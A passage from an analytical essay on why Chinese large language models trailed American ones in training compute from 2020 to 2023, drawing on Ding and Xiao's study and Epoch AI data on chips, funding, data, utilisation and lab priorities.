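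Large training runs also require enough text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, but only about 259 billion were available for PanGu-α. At 32.5% utilisation, the whole of Cloud Brain II would have trained PanGu-α on all of that text once in under two weeks, even though the model was larger than GPT-3.

### What outside analysts found

Ding and Xiao published the first detailed English-language study of large Chinese models in April 2023, for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They chose 26 models from 2020 to 2022, mainly by parameter count and training compute. They read the models' papers, followed discussions on the Chinese platforms WeChat and Zhihu, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories.

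They concluded that some Chinese models had matched or passed GPT-3 in training compute, which is roughly right for GLM-130B, whose compute they undercounted, and perhaps for a later version of ERNIE. But their two examples, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, don't support the conclusion. Yuan 1.0 used less compute than GPT-3 when both totals count the same operations, and the figure they gave for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is actually GPT-3's.

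The other findings on compute are more reliable. Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported not using Nvidia GPUs. Some teams also trained for less time than they could have. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on 128 A100s for 120 days, but stopped after 35.

The study's numbers need checking before reuse. Nine of the 26 models have no compute estimate. The entry for ERNIE 3.0, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model, is about 10,000 times too low for the 375 billion training tokens listed beside it. The sample also mixes very different projects, including a 345-million-parameter model that needed one GPU for a few minutes. Ding and Xiao used parameter counts as a rough guide to performance, which overstates the performance of mixture-of-experts models.

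Epoch AI has since built a much larger dataset. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 models worldwide trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024. American organisations developed 43 of them and Chinese ones 19. To find Chinese models, they searched Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" and checked the first 100 results for each, then went through two rankings of models on Chinese tests.

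The count measures how many organisations could train at a moderate scale. It gives little information about the largest runs, because GPT-4 and a model with a hundredth of its compute each count as one. The threshold is about a third of GPT-3's training compute, so it excludes PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ. Rahman and colleagues also found 86 models that might have passed the threshold, but their developers had published too little to tell. The researchers could not count models that laboratories had kept secret.

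Deciding which compute counts as Chinese can also be difficult. Epoch AI's database lists TigerBot-70B, from the Chinese company Tigerobo, at 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. About four-fifths of that went into training Llama 2, the American model that Tigerobo built on.

Epoch AI's January 2025 data show that training compute for the largest language and multimodal models had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere since late 2021. At their pace, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level that others had reached by January 2025. The comparison excludes derived models and covers 49 Chinese models and 60 others, each among the ten largest in its group when it came out.

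At that rate, compute grows about eightfold in two years. Projecting both trends back to October 2021 gives a gap of less than a factor of two, close to the difference between Yuan 1.0 and Gopher. The result is fairly robust. With only the largest model in each group, the growth rates are 3.1 and 4.2 times a year, and a different fit of the Chinese trend gives 3.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have missed more Chinese models than foreign ones, though it thinks this matters little for the largest models.

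A lag in compute does not imply an equal lag in ability. On Epoch AI's index of test results, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, much less than the two-year lag in compute.

### Chips and money

A shortage of chips cannot explain why Chinese teams took two years to match GPT-3's training compute. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an international research project that trained a 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer. The project used 384 A100s for about three and a half months, with four spare servers. Training took 1.08 million GPU-hours, almost the same as GLM-130B. Several Chinese organisations had more hardware than the project used in 2021, and Nvidia could still sell them as much as they wanted.

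In Epoch AI's preferred fit, growth in Chinese training compute slowed in October 2021, ten months before the US stopped A100 sales. The exact month is uncertain because it comes from fitting two straight lines to scattered points, and the alternative fit puts the change in April 2021. Either date is too early for the controls on Nvidia to have caused the slowdown. The Huawei rules are a more plausible cause, but they affected only the minority of teams that used Ascend chips.

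Limited access to chips is a much stronger explanation at GPT-4's scale. Hardly any Chinese company had 10,000 GPUs in early 2023, let alone 25,000, and buying more was becoming difficult. ByteDance, one of the exceptions, trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 11,200 A100s to test its software, and Epoch AI's database puts the compute at 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, because US controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production in China expensive and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

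Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 cloud prices. GPT-3's compute would therefore have cost perhaps a few million dollars, which was a lot for a university laboratory but very little for Alibaba or Tencent. When Alibaba cut PLUG's training on 128 GPUs from 120 days to 35, it could surely have afforded the other 85 days, so the decision seems to reflect priorities more than cost.

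State funding filled some of the gap for researchers. Ding and Xiao thought that laboratories such as Peng Cheng and BAAI, which pool money and people from government, industry and universities, were better suited to large models than ordinary research grants. But the GLM-130B team, whose earlier work BAAI had supported, had to wait months for a machine.

Funding became a bigger problem for independent companies once training costs rose. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Neither comparison applies to 2021, when High-Flyer alone was building a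 cluster larger than the one Google used for PaLM.

### Data, people and priorities

Chinese training text was scarce at first. In April 2021 the PanGu-α team knew of only three Chinese collections larger than 100 GB. By October at least four exceeded 1 TB, and Inspur's had 5 TB. Inspur filtered 866 TB of web pages from Common Crawl down to 12 TB of Chinese articles, and then to 4.2 TB of good text.

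Inspur's 5 TB of text would be about 1.2 trillion tokens at PanGu-α's ratio of tokens to gigabytes, nearly seven times what Yuan 1.0 used. Data therefore did not limit Chinese training runs of GPT-3's size after 2021. A model on GPT-4's scale would have needed far more text than the Chinese web offered, but Chinese teams could also collect English text, as they did for GLM-130B.

A lack of skilled engineers would show up as low utilisation. Yuan's developers reached 45% of their GPUs' peak, the same as Nvidia's own engineers. On a stricter measure that excludes repeated operations, Zeng and colleagues reached 32.5% with GLM-130B, compared with 46.2% for PaLM. This difference accounts for only a factor of 1.4 in the eightfold compute gap. Experience with Ascend and Sunway machines was much scarcer, and low utilisation on them wasted far more compute.

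Some of the most ambitious Chinese projects prioritized parameter count over training compute. Wu Dao 2.0, M6-10T, BaGuaLu and PanGu-Σ all have over a trillion parameters, but none is known to have had a long, compute-heavy training run. The dense PanGu-α was also trained on little data for its size, with about 0.2 tokens per parameter compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. According to Ding and Xiao, competition to build larger models eased after DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022 and showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. A common rule of thumb based on Chinchilla is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, PanGu-α's compute would have suited a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens.

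American laboratories also focused too much on model size, including with GPT-3 and PaLM, so that focus explains wasted compute better than it explains how little compute Chinese teams used. Google differed in how much of a machine it would commit to training. It trained PaLM on all 6,144 TPUs for 50 days and on half of them for another two weeks. PanGu-α's training had to make room for other experiments, and GLM-130B's had to fit within a 60-day loan of computing hardware.

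That changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, Tencent, vivo and DeepSeek had each trained a model with at least 2.5 times GPT-3's compute. New hardware doesn't explain the increase, at least for DeepSeek. High-Flyer probably had all 10,000 of its A100s by the end of 2022, but it only started hiring people to build a language model around that time.
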